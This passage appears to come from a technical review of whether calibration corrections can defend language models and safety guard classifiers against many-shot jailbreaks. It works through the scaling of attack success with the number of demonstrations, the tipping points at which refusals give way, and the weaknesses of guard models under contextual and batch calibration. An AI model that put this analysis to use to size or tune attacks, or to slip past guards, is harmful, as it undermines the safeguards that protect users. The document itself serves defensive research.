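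Subtracting the batch average removes the typical content of the batch along with the effect of the prompt, so the correction works best when the labels are roughly balanced. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If a batch contains 98 harmless requests with log-odds of refusal of −5 and two harmful ones with log-odds of 3, the average is −4.84. Subtracting it moves the harmless requests to −0.16, which raises the model's chance of refusing each of them from under 1% to 46%, even without an attack.

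The correction is also harder to apply in practice, because test items in an experiment all share one prompt, whereas an attacker's prompt usually comes with a single real request. The defender would have to run a panel of reference requests after each suspicious prompt, since a running average over all users would mix their prompts together and not estimate the effect of any one of them. Running the same panel after an ordinary prompt as well would solve the unbalanced-traffic problem, because the average change between the two runs is b(C) by definition. It would not remove the interaction, and an attacker may find ways to distort the measurements.

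#### A balanced set of labelled examples

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) used labelled questions, so they didn't need a balanced stream of inputs. They took about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, averaged the log-probability of each answer option, and subtracted that average from the option's log-probability. Larger sets helped only marginally. For refusals, the equivalent set would be 50 requests that the model should refuse and 50 that it should answer. A corrected log-odds of zero would then lie midway between the averages of the two groups, which is a more sensible boundary than the score for the input "N/A".

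However, a correction estimated in one setting usually fails in another. Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction computed for one prompt format on another, and counted the transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10.4% of these transfers succeeded. Transfers between related models did no better, and those between datasets succeeded 21.9% of the time. These results suggest that a defender could not compute one correction in advance and apply it to every attack.

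### Labels of several tokens

The methods described so far are easiest to apply when each label is a single token. Refusals are longer, and because a phrase's probability is the product of its token probabilities, long phrases score low even when each token is likely. For example, a ten-token refusal with a probability of 0.8 at every step has a total probability of 0.11, so it ranks below a one-token "Sure" with a probability of 0.20.

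*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) instead uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the probability of an n-token label. In the example, the refusal would score 0.8 against 0.2. The geometric mean creates a new bias toward stock phrases whose later tokens are almost certain given the first few. The paper's method, normalised contextual calibration, therefore divides each label's length-adjusted score by its average score on five content-free inputs.

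On eight labelling tasks, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 54.2 with raw probabilities, 15.4 with contextual calibration applied to whole labels, and 63.5 with the normalised version. Contextual calibration lowered the score because long labels had tiny probabilities on blank inputs, and dividing by those probabilities inflated their scores. The normalised version can also lower scores, mostly on easy tasks where the demonstrations already cover every label. On a four-topic news task, it lowered the same model's score from 83.8 to 78.0.

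Adjusting scores for length solves only part of the problem for refusals. It allows a fair comparison of one particular refusal with one particular compliant opening. But the log-odds of refusal depend on the total probability of all refusals, and length-adjusted scores can't be summed to get that total because they are no longer probabilities.

### What a single shift cannot change

In the worked example, the blank input gave a shift of 1.39 in log-odds, which made the model refuse both the harmful request and the borderline harmless one. The harmful request reaches the threshold at a shift of 0.85 and the borderline one at 1.10, so any shift between those values would have given the right outcome for both.

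Zhou and colleagues' adjustable version of batch calibration could use this gap. It multiplies the estimated bias by a strength γ, chosen to give the best results on labelled examples. In the worked example, a γ of 0.7 would give a shift of 0.97 and refusal probabilities of 0.53 for the harmful request and 0.47 for the borderline one. On Zhou and colleagues' 13 tasks, adjusting the strength raised average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%.

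No choice of γ would help if the two requests were in the wrong order. To see why, let k(C) be any correction that depends only on the prompt, and take two requests x and y that follow the same prompt. Their corrected log-odds are L(x, C) − k(C) and L(y, C) − k(C). The difference between them is

[ L(x, C) − k(C) ] − [ L(y, C) − k(C) ] = L(x, C) − L(y, C)

The correction shifts both requests' log-odds of refusal by the same amount, so it doesn't change which is higher. Because probability rises with log-odds, the order of the refusal probabilities also stays the same. If the attack had reduced the harmful request's refusal probability to 0.22 and left the harmless borderline request's at 0.25, any shift large enough to make the model refuse the harmful request would also make it refuse the harmless one.

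The proof covers contextual, domain-context and batch calibration, because each of them subtracts one number per prompt. It applies only within a prompt, because two prompts can receive different corrections, and a request in a manipulated conversation can then move above one from an ordinary conversation in the ranking. The proof also makes the interaction term, i(x, C), central to the proposal. If an attack lowers only b(C), the ranking stays the same and a good estimate of the shift can restore every decision, but if it lowers i(x, C) for harmful requests in particular, the ranking may already be wrong before the correction is applied.

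#### Changing the slope

Gundem and colleagues proposed supervised calibration to get beyond this limit. For two labels, it replaces the model's log-odds L with

w × L + a

where the slope w and the intercept a come from labelled data. Fixing w at 1 gives an ordinary shift. A negative w reverses the decision boundary, so that the inputs the model thought most likely to be positive become the most likely to be negative. In their illustration, a model is right only 30% of the time because it has the two classes mostly backwards. The best possible shift brings it to 50%, and a reversal with a suitable threshold brings it to 80%.

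This can happen in practice, at least between similar labels. On a five-point sentiment task, shifts raised the accuracy of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24% to 25%, while supervised calibration raised it to 44%. Supervised calibration had learned a slope of −0.19 for telling "negative" from "very negative". With just two labels, though, a single slope can only keep or reverse the order of all the requests, so it cannot move one harmful request past one harmless request while leaving the others in place.

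The labelled data are a bigger problem. Supervised calibration treats the demonstrations in the prompt as correctly labelled, hides some of them from the model, and fits w and a using the model's predictions on the hidden ones. In a many-shot attack, the attacker wrote those demonstrations and labelled them all "comply", so a correction fitted to them would help the attack. The defender would need separate examples with trusted labels, including some that should be refused.

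Confidence calibration usually multiplies the log-odds by a positive slope and adds no intercept, so it never changes a two-label decision. Multiplying log-odds of 2 in favour of refusal by one half gives 1, which is a less confident refusal but still a refusal. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small network to predict how likely a model's label is to be correct, then rescaled the model's scores to match. With randomly chosen demonstrations, this cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%. A moderator could use this kind of method to identify doubtful refusals, but the method could not restore a refusal that an attack had turned into an answer.

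### What each method needs

Every method here needs the probability of each label or the logits used to compute it. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the methods also need a finite set of labels, which free-form answers do not have. A developer who runs the model can read the logits, while an outside user may have to estimate probabilities by sampling. The methods otherwise differ in the resources they need.

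| Method | Reference or fitted quantity | Extra model runs for each prompt | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Score on a content-free input | One per content-free input, typically one to three | None |
| Domain-context calibration | Average score on random words from the task | About 20 | Unlabelled texts |
| Pointwise mutual information | Score of each answer after a domain string | One per candidate answer | A hand-written string |
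| Batch calibration | Average score over real inputs | None if the inputs already share the prompt, otherwise one per input | About 10 unlabelled inputs |
| Balanced labelled averages | Average score over a balanced set | One per labelled input | About 100 labelled inputs |
| Normalised contextual calibration | Length-adjusted score on content-free inputs | Each label scored on five inputs | None |
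| Supervised calibration | Fitted slope and intercept | Many: 2 to 13 times the running time of simple shifts with four demonstrations | Labelled demonstrations |

Dhar and colleagues add that the bias-subtracting methods assume randomly sampled demonstrations. Attackers choose theirs deliberately. The algebra doesn't depend on how the demonstrations were chosen, but the published accuracy figures do, so they may overstate how well the methods work on an attacker's prompt.

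### How often the corrections rescue ordinary labelling

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) reports the hardest recent test. It uses "label collapse" to mean that a model gives the same label whatever the input. The test covered two conventional models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and three diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All five had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

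Guo and Yuan had five models label short texts using 20 pairs of words. Some pairs suited the task, such as positive/negative, and others were arbitrary, such as circle/square. One pair was safe/unsafe. They used up to 30 demonstrations in four orders, with equal numbers of each label whenever the total was even, and 200 test inputs per condition. They counted a condition as collapsed when at least 80% of the answers were the same label and accuracy was near chance. With circle/square, all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the input. Majority-label bias cannot explain this, because the demonstrations were balanced. In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model collapsed to the label it already favoured before it saw any demonstrations.

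To compare corrections, they took 86 combinations of model and label pair with eight demonstrations each. Of these, 45 had collapsed.

| Correction | Collapsed cases brought back to balance |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 of 45 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 4 of 45 |
| Normalised contextual calibration | 0 of 15 tested |
| Batch calibration | 45 of 45, with accuracy restored in 36 |

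Batch calibration's perfect score overstates its success, because subtracting the average from a set of scores usually puts about half of them on each side of zero, even if the scores are noise. Its real achievement is restoring accuracy in 36 cases, where the model still ranked the inputs well but a single shift in the scores hid this. In the other nine, the ranking contained no useful information, so no shift could have restored accuracy. The test sets were also evenly balanced, which suits batch calibration best, but real chatbot traffic is not.

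Pointwise mutual information did poorly because Guo and Yuan used the variant that subtracts the model's score for the same input without demonstrations, which removes much of the content along with the bias. This variant also broke 5 of the 41 combinations that had been working, while contextual calibration broke 2.

Contextual calibration failed because it often underestimated the bias, a problem that matters more to the refusal proposal. In all 38 of the most severe collapses, the model's predictions on content-free inputs leaned in the same direction as the collapse, but often not far enough. Guo and Yuan divided the lean on content-free inputs by the average lean on real ones. When this ratio was below 0.55, the correction never worked (0 of 18 cases). When it was 0.8 or above, the correction worked in four cases out of five. A defender who relied on "N/A" as the content-free input might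 detect that a prompt had weakened refusals but underestimate by how much.

Label-bias corrections can become less effective as the number of demonstrations grows. Contextual calibration kept one diffusion model's predictions balanced between "positive" and "negative" with up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" every time. This result covers only one model and one pair of labels, but many-shot attacks use long runs of demonstrations, so it is worth testing whether the same happens with refusals.

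Contextual calibration rebalanced 10 of 19 collapsed cases in the conventional models, but only 6 of 26 in the diffusion models. The gap between batch calibration and contextual calibration widened with four labels instead of two, and two more diffusion models. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. A defence that sorted responses into full answers, limited answers and refusals would have three labels, so contextual calibration, which had only modest success with two, might do worse.

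Collapse is an extreme failure, and a recent chat model has less label bias to correct on ordinary tasks. Bhatt and Ivanova tried three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of yes/no reading questions, the accuracy of the version without instruction tuning rose from 59.0% to 70.8% with contextual calibration, 85.5% with batch calibration and 87.9% with balanced labelled averages. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6%, and no method added more than 2.8 points. Across all ten datasets, balanced labelled averages changed the tuned model's accuracy by −0.4 to +5.8 points. On four-option exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the untuned model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

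All these figures come from reading the scores of fixed labels. Guo and Yuan also built contextual calibration into the diffusion models' text generation. It cleanly repaired only 4 of 96 conditions, though not all 96 had collapsed. They did not try this with the conventional models, which generate text as most chatbots do.

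## Why a fixed shift toward refusal runs out

Contextual calibration can stop working as demonstrations accumulate, as it did on one of Guo and Yuan's diffusion models. Instead of measuring the bias in each prompt, a developer might add one constant, large enough to outweigh an attack, to the log-odds of refusal in every conversation. The faster a model's tendency to comply grows as demonstrations are added, the fewer demonstrations it would take to overcome the constant.

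### The Bayesian account

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe in-context learning as working out which task a prompt illustrates. The model starts with a prior probability for each task it learned in training and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with every demonstration. (A rival account likens demonstrations to a temporary fine-tuning of the model.) For an attack, two tasks are enough: playing an assistant that answers harmful requests, and playing one that refuses them. Let p₁ be the probability of a demonstration under the compliant assistant and p₂ its probability under the refusing one. After n demonstrations:

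odds of the compliant assistant = prior odds × (p₁ / p₂)^(u × n)

The fitted number u allows one demonstration to count as more or less than one update, since real demonstrations run to many tokens and some are more informative than others. The formula treats all n demonstrations as equally strong evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the compliant assistant = ln(prior odds) + g × n, where g = u × ln(p₁ / p₂)

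For now, we assume that the model complies with exactly this probability. In an invented example, the log-odds of complying start at −5, u is 1, and each demonstration has probability 0.42 under the compliant assistant and 0.38 under the refusing one. Then g is ln(0.42/0.38), or about 0.1, and complying becomes more likely than refusing at 50 demonstrations. If a developer adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal, the log-odds of complying start at −7, and it takes 70 demonstrations.

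| Demonstrations | Chance of complying, no shift | Chance of complying, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 12% |
| 70 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

A shift of d delays the tipping point by d/g demonstrations, which here is 10 per unit of shift. To delay the tipping point to 500 demonstrations, the developer would need a shift of 45. For a harmless request whose log-odds of refusal were −5, that shift would raise them to +40, so the model would refuse the request every time, even without an attack.

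*Belief Dynamics* comes close to testing this directly. It used yes/no questions about personas, such as a psychopathic one, and prompts with up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona. It also steered the model by a fixed amount, which in its theory is a constant shift in log-odds. When steered against the persona, Llama-3.1-8B needed more examples to adopt it, but with long prompts it gave persona-matching answers almost every time at every steering strength in the working range. Steering beyond that range did not help, because the answers became random. The paper's formula for the tipping point predicted the observed one with a correlation of 0.97.

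In the same study, the larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed many more. A fixed shift is nearly useless when g is large. If each demonstration added 1 to the log-odds instead of 0.1, a shift of 2 would offset only two demonstrations instead of 20. But not every model learns harmful compliance that quickly, and GPT-OSS-20B hardly learned it at all in Dai and Patel's tests.

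### When later demonstrations count for less

The straight line in the example is the attacker's best case, because later demonstrations usually add less than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics* allows for this by replacing g × n with a power of n:

log-odds of complying = start + γ × n^β, with β below 1

If β is 0.5, the start is still −5, and γ is set so that the balance again tips at 50 demonstrations, a shift of 2 means the demonstrations have to contribute 7 instead of 5. Their contribution is proportional to the square root of their number, so the attacker needs (7/5)² = 1.96 times as many, or 98.

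A different power law is older in this literature. It describes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a high value means an unlikely answer. Anil and colleagues, who described many-shot attacks in 2024, found that the NLL falls with the number of demonstrations roughly as

NLL = A × n^(−α)

On log-log axes, this power law is a straight line with slope −α and intercept ln(A). In a two-way choice between complying and refusing, the NLL of complying is ln(2), or 0.69, at even odds. If the developer subtracts 2 from the log-odds of complying, the demonstrations must raise the uncorrected log-odds to 2 to reach even odds. That corresponds to an uncorrected probability of 0.88 and an NLL of 0.127. The NLL must therefore fall by a further factor of 5.46, and with α at 0.5 that takes 5.46², or about 30, times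 as many demonstrations as without the correction. The multiplier does not depend on A, so it is the same whether the model was easy or hard to attack.

| Assumed growth | Tipping point, no shift | Tipping point, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds rise in proportion to n | 50 | 70 |
| Log-odds rise with the square root of n | 50 | 98 |
| NLL falls with the square root of n | 50 | about 1,490 |

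The exponents are invented, but they illustrate how the same constant can be nearly useless under one curve and a serious obstacle under another. Even so, 1,490 demonstrations of about 125 tokens each come to some 186,000 tokens, which fits in the prompt of a current long-context model.

A fixed shift can work at any prompt length only if the log-odds of complying have an upper limit. They would have one if the compliant assistant in the Bayesian account still refused 1% of harmful requests. The limit would be ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, and a larger shift would keep refusal more likely than compliance however many demonstrations the attacker added. (Power laws often include a constant that stops the NLL from reaching zero, which has the same effect.) But a shift of 4.6 also raises the log-odds of refusing a harmless request from −5 to −0.4, so the model refuses it 40% of the time.

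### Which curve do real models follow?

The data do not settle this. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, first using small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences from five known sources. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve did best, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% and 11.4% for the other two.

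That advantage disappeared on real chat models. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four curves, this time fitted to all the points, were between 16.0% and 16.8%. The logistic curve had the smallest error, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with Bayesian learning, not as proof that language models learn this way. The uncertainty matters to a defender because curves that fit equally well over the observed range can imply very different tipping points beyond it.

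They also used the Bayesian curve to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The tests included harmful requests and questions about three unpleasant personas. Instruction training lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviours, but as demonstrations accumulated, the probability of those behaviours saturated in both versions. On this reading, instruction training acted as a fixed shift, and adding a constant to the log-odds of refusal would be another shift of the same kind.

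I would not rely much on the exact reading, because it comes from one pair of models and from the parameters of one curve, when other curves fit equally well.

In the experiments on artificial sequences, enough fine-tuning on one of the five sources moved the small models' prior and also made them lose some of their knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more data before the prior moved. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation for instruction training, compared with pretraining, to make models lose knowledge in this way.

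### Training that changes the slope

Anil and colleagues tried fine-tuning against the attack and found that it raised the intercept of the power law but left the slope unchanged. An attacker can overcome a higher intercept, like any fixed shift, by supplying more demonstrations. When α is 0.5, doubling A means the attacker needs four times as many.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Many were attacks containing at least eight demonstrations of bad behaviour, either answering harmful questions or insulting the user, followed by a final answer that refused the harmful question or replied without an insult. In the main experiment, the model learned only from that final answer. The other examples were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's conversational behaviour, and number-sequence puzzles, to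 preserve its ability to learn from examples.

They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes the markers for user and assistant turns from anything a user submits. Half of the training attacks were formatted as they would appear after sanitisation. They tested on 100 attacks from each of four datasets, with up to 48 demonstrations, and fitted lines to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful or insulting answer. In the untuned model, the NLL fell steadily as demonstrations were added. Sanitisation flattened the slope significantly, and fine-tuning flattened it further, often to zero. Combining the two worked best, giving a flatter slope and a higher NLL throughout.

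Ackerman and Panickssery also had two other models judge the answers to the longest attacks. The table gives the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Test set | Untuned | Untuned, sanitised | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
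| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The protection carried over to harmful requests from the second and third sources, which were not used in training. Sanitisation alone was enough for all three sets of harmful requests, but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to follow an invented dialogue without the usual markers. They expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage over sanitisation in larger models.

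A fixed shift would make the model refuse more of everything, but the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench than the original did. It refused slightly, but not significantly, more of 200 toxic prompts. It was also essentially as accurate as the original at learning a new task from up to 64 examples, which paired strings of ones and zeros with strings of "odds" and "evens". On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, it scored 7.73 against the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance.

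The fine-tuned model's style in long, friendly conversations got worse. When the judges saw both models' replies to ordinary questions side by side, they preferred the untuned model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. When the judges rated replies one at a time, the two models did not differ significantly in appropriateness. Ackerman and Panickssery think that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce the problem.

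The researchers attribute the change in slope this time to the sanitised attacks in the training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Where some slope remains, a long enough attack should still succeed. On one dataset, they estimated that harmful answers begin when the NLL drops to about 1.0, which the fine-tuned model would reach at roughly 256 demonstrations. That many demonstrations take up about 32,000 tokens, four times what they could fit into this model's prompt, but newer models can easily fit that many. They suggest that training on longer attacks might extend the protection.

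Another attempted defence added vectors to the model's internal state to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Every setting was either too weak to hinder the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary learning from examples. These vectors did not represent refusal, so their failure is little evidence about whether steering toward refusal would work.

### Measuring the shift again in every prompt

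Contextual calibration and similar methods measure the bias again after each prompt instead of applying a fixed shift, so the correction can grow with the attack. In the running example, a harmful request starts with log-odds of refusal of 5, and 200 demonstrations lower them by 20, to −15. If the same demonstrations lower the log-odds measured on a reference input by 20, subtracting the change brings the request back to 5. The same would happen after 2,000 demonstrations if both still fell by equal amounts.

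A fixed shift moves the intercept, whereas a re-estimated one can cancel the slope. How much of the slope it cancels depends on how much of the change the reference input registers. If the reading captures a fraction f of the effect on the harmful request, each demonstration still adds (1 − f) × g to the corrected log-odds of complying, and the tipping point becomes

n = 50 / (1 − f)

A reading that captures 90% of the effect moves the tipping point from 50 to 500 demonstrations, and one that captures 80% moves it to 250. At 55%, the level below which contextual calibration never worked in Guo and Yuan's labelling tests, the tipping point moves only to 111. An imperfect re-estimated correction therefore also fails eventually, but it multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, while a fixed shift only adds a set number.

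In the three-term split of the log-odds, escaping the limit requires the interaction i(x, C) to stay small as the prompt grows. An interaction that is negligible after 10 demonstrations can determine the outcome after 500 if each demonstration adds a little to it.

#### Why the interaction may be large

The Bayesian account itself gives a reason for doubt. In that account, demonstrations add to the log-odds of the compliant assistant over the refusing one, but the defender corrects the log-odds of refusing. These log-odds differ when the assistants treat some requests alike. Suppose the refusing assistant declines 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while the compliant assistant declines 1% of both. After 100 demonstrations, the log-odds of the compliant assistant have risen from −5 to 5, and the log-odds of refusing a harmful request have fallen from 4.1 to −4.1. The log-odds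 of refusing a harmless request, or a blank one that both assistants treat as harmless, have not changed.

A reading from "N/A" would therefore miss the attack. A defender who used a panel of harmful requests instead would measure the full drop of 8.2 and restore the refusal. But adding 8.2 for every request that comes after the prompt would raise the probability of refusing a harmless request from 1% to 97%.

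The persona questions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* show the same gap with real models. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a long run of examples contains about as many of each and gives a model little reason to favour either word on a blank input. Yet the models learned the personas, which means the examples changed their answers in opposite directions depending on the question. A correction for a lean toward "Yes" would have had almost nothing to remove.

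Neither that study nor Arora and colleagues measured the interaction for refusals. Both fitted their curves to averages over many prompts and questions, which hides differences between individual requests. The closest evidence is Jordan's comparison of related and unrelated pairings, which involved only a single earlier turn. Anyone who can read a model's logits could easily measure the interaction directly by placing the same demonstrations before harmful, borderline and harmless requests, adding more demonstrations, and recording whether the log-odds of refusal fall at the same rate for all three.

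If they fall at different rates, the defender could apply the large correction only to requests that look harmful. But the defender would need a guard model to identify those requests, and a service with a reliable one could block them without correcting anything.

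## Tests of the corrections on safety classifiers

Label-bias corrections suit guard models better than other safety systems, and the closest published test is the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues. The guard models it tested are now old, but anyone using these corrections for safety today would face the same problems.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets: seven sets of requests, four sets of answers, and one set of requests disguised by known attacks, with the answers they drew. Six of the guards could judge requests, and all nine could judge answers. The study compared three corrections:

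- Temperature scaling, a form of confidence calibration, divides the logits by a single number. Liu and colleagues chose that number using XSTest and then applied it to every dataset.
- Contextual calibration took its reading from a single space in place of the text.
- Batch calibration treated each entire test set as one batch.

The measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On requests, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards, though often only slightly. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, went from 16.1% to 15.4%. The sixth guard, WildGuard, rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers, contextual calibration raised the ECE of seven of the nine guards, including MD-Judge, which went from 11.4% to 33.3%.

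A guard's ECE can fall without the guard catching more attacks. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on answers for eight of the nine guards, although it never changes a two-label decision. The comparison of corrections reports only ECE, so it does not show whether a corrected guard would stop more attacks, or how many more.

### What the guards make of a blank request

The table gives each guard's reading on a blank request and the shift that contextual calibration derives from it. The last column leaves out two datasets that contain only harmful requests. (The shifts and the last column are calculations from the published figures.)

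| Guard | Probability of "safe" on a blank request | Shift in log-odds of "unsafe" | Average ECE, all seven sets | Average ECE, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | +1.1 | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | +4.5 | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | +2.3 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | −0.9 | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
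| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | +0.1 | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | +5.3 | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

WildGuard gives a blank request a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction adds ln(0.995/0.005), or about 5.3, to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every request. WildGuard then passes a request only if it originally rated the request safer than a blank one. For example, the correction raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%.

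A guard that calls every request unsafe with full confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on a dataset of only harmful requests, so a lower ECE on such a dataset can be misleading. After correction, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful requests, and from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench. It rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where 69% of the requests are safe, and also rose on three of the other four mixed sets.

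The harmful-only sets also account for much of the apparent success with other guards. They make up two of the seven sets in the average, and any shift toward "unsafe" improves the scores on them. On the five mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only the original Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive.

Aegis Defensive, from NVIDIA, is the only guard biased toward "unsafe" on a blank request. The correction made it more lenient, so label-bias correction can weaken a guard as well as strengthen it. The guard's expected calibration error fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on the OpenAI dataset but rose from 9.7% to 17.7% on SimpleSafetyTests.

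The results on disguised requests follow the same pattern. Contextual calibration lowered ECE from 59.6% to 35.0% for Llama Guard 2 and from 34.9% to 26.2% for WildGuard, but raised it from 40.4% to 54.5% for Aegis Defensive. The ECE of the other three guards fell by 1.9 to 10.6 percentage points. A shift toward "unsafe" can only add warnings, so the five guards that improved must have caught at least as many attacks as before. But the attack set contains only attempts to obtain harmful material, so it cannot show how many harmless requests the same shift would block.

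These results are also only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks. The blank replaces everything the attacker wrote, so the measured bias is the same for every request. The attacker cannot tamper with this measurement, but it also excludes any bias the attack creates. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a fixed shift that removes a guard's built-in bias, not a correction for bias created by demonstrations.

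Even the built-in bias is hard to measure, because the estimate depends on the text used as the blank request. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the request was a space, but 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe". A correction based on the space would shift the log-odds of every request by 1.1 toward "unsafe", while one based on the word would shift them by 1.5 toward "safe".

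### Why answers are harder to correct

Guards read the request along with the answer they judge, so Liu and colleagues replaced both with a space to apply contextual calibration. Most guards then leaned strongly toward "safe", and MD-Judge gave that label a probability of 89.3%. That verdict is sensible because an empty answer contains nothing harmful, but contextual calibration treats it as a bias. For MD-Judge, the correction adds 2.1 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every answer. This ruined the scores of a guard that had the lowest average ECE on answers before the correction.

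The reading also changes if only the answer is blank. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank answer to a blank request a 98.8% probability of being safe. With real requests and blank answers, the average probability was 62.9% when the requests were safe and 16.4% when they were unsafe. The guard's output therefore depended partly on the request, although its task was to classify the answer.

Newer guards have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. When the request was unsafe, Qwen3Guard, a 2025 guard from Alibaba, labelled 42 percentage points more of the answers unsafe, and WildGuard labelled 31 points more. The share hardly changed for two guards that use separate instructions for judging requests and answers. Separate instructions address the cause, whereas subtracting a constant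 cannot remove an influence that varies between requests.

### When most of a batch is harmful

Batch calibration raised all six guards' average ECE on requests. Liu and colleagues suspect that an uneven mix of labels in the test sets caused the increase.

Suppose a guard gives harmful inputs a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and safe inputs a 0.1 probability. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5 and the correction changes nothing. If 90% of the batch is harmful, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For an input that the guard scored 0.7 unsafe, the correction divides 0.7 by 0.82, which gives 0.85, and divides the remaining 0.3 by 0.18, the average probability of "safe", which gives 1.67. Rescaling the two results to sum to 1 gives a 0.34 probability of "unsafe", so the guard passes an input it had flagged.

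When harmful inputs are rare, as in ordinary chatbot traffic, the error is in the opposite direction. The measured results fit this explanation. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every request is harmful, batch calibration raised the ECE of all six guards, including Llama Guard 3 from 7.6% to 24.9%. It also raised the ECE of all six on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests of which 87% are safe. On a more balanced set, with 44% harmful requests, it lowered the ECE of five of the six. Ordinary changes in traffic are enough to cause this problem, though an attacker could also skew a batch on purpose.

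### Ranking an input correctly but labelling it wrongly

Shifting the scores can catch a harmful input that falls below the threshold, but only if the model still ranks it above the safe ones. An audit from November 2026 shows whether the model ranked missed inputs correctly, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested fourteen open vision-language models with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters, all of them general-purpose models rather than dedicated guards. Each model received a photograph and a request, with an instruction to answer SAFE or UNSAFE, and its score was the log-odds of UNSAFE.

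In one example, the user asks for the best settings for photographing moving trains. One photograph shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken from the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the rail yard and 26.9% for the track, so it ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% and 70.4%, and labelled both correctly.

The main test used 600 such pairs from a benchmark called MSSBench. For each model, Barrios and Barrios measured four quantities:

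- R is the share of pairs in which the unsafe scene scores higher than the safe one.
- A is the share of individual scenes that the model labels correctly.
- A* is the share it would label correctly with the best single threshold for all scenes.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe scene scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, even if they come from different pairs.

The gap between ranking and labelling then splits into three parts:

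R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC)

The threshold part, A* − A, can be recovered with a better shared threshold, so it is the most that a constant label-bias correction could gain. The overlap part, AUROC − A*, arises because some safe scenes score higher than some unsafe ones. The within-pair part, R − AUROC, comes from scenes that the model ranks correctly against their partner but not against scenes from other pairs.

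| | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly (R) | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Scenes labelled correctly (A) | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Threshold part | 9.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Overlap part | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Within-pair part | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |

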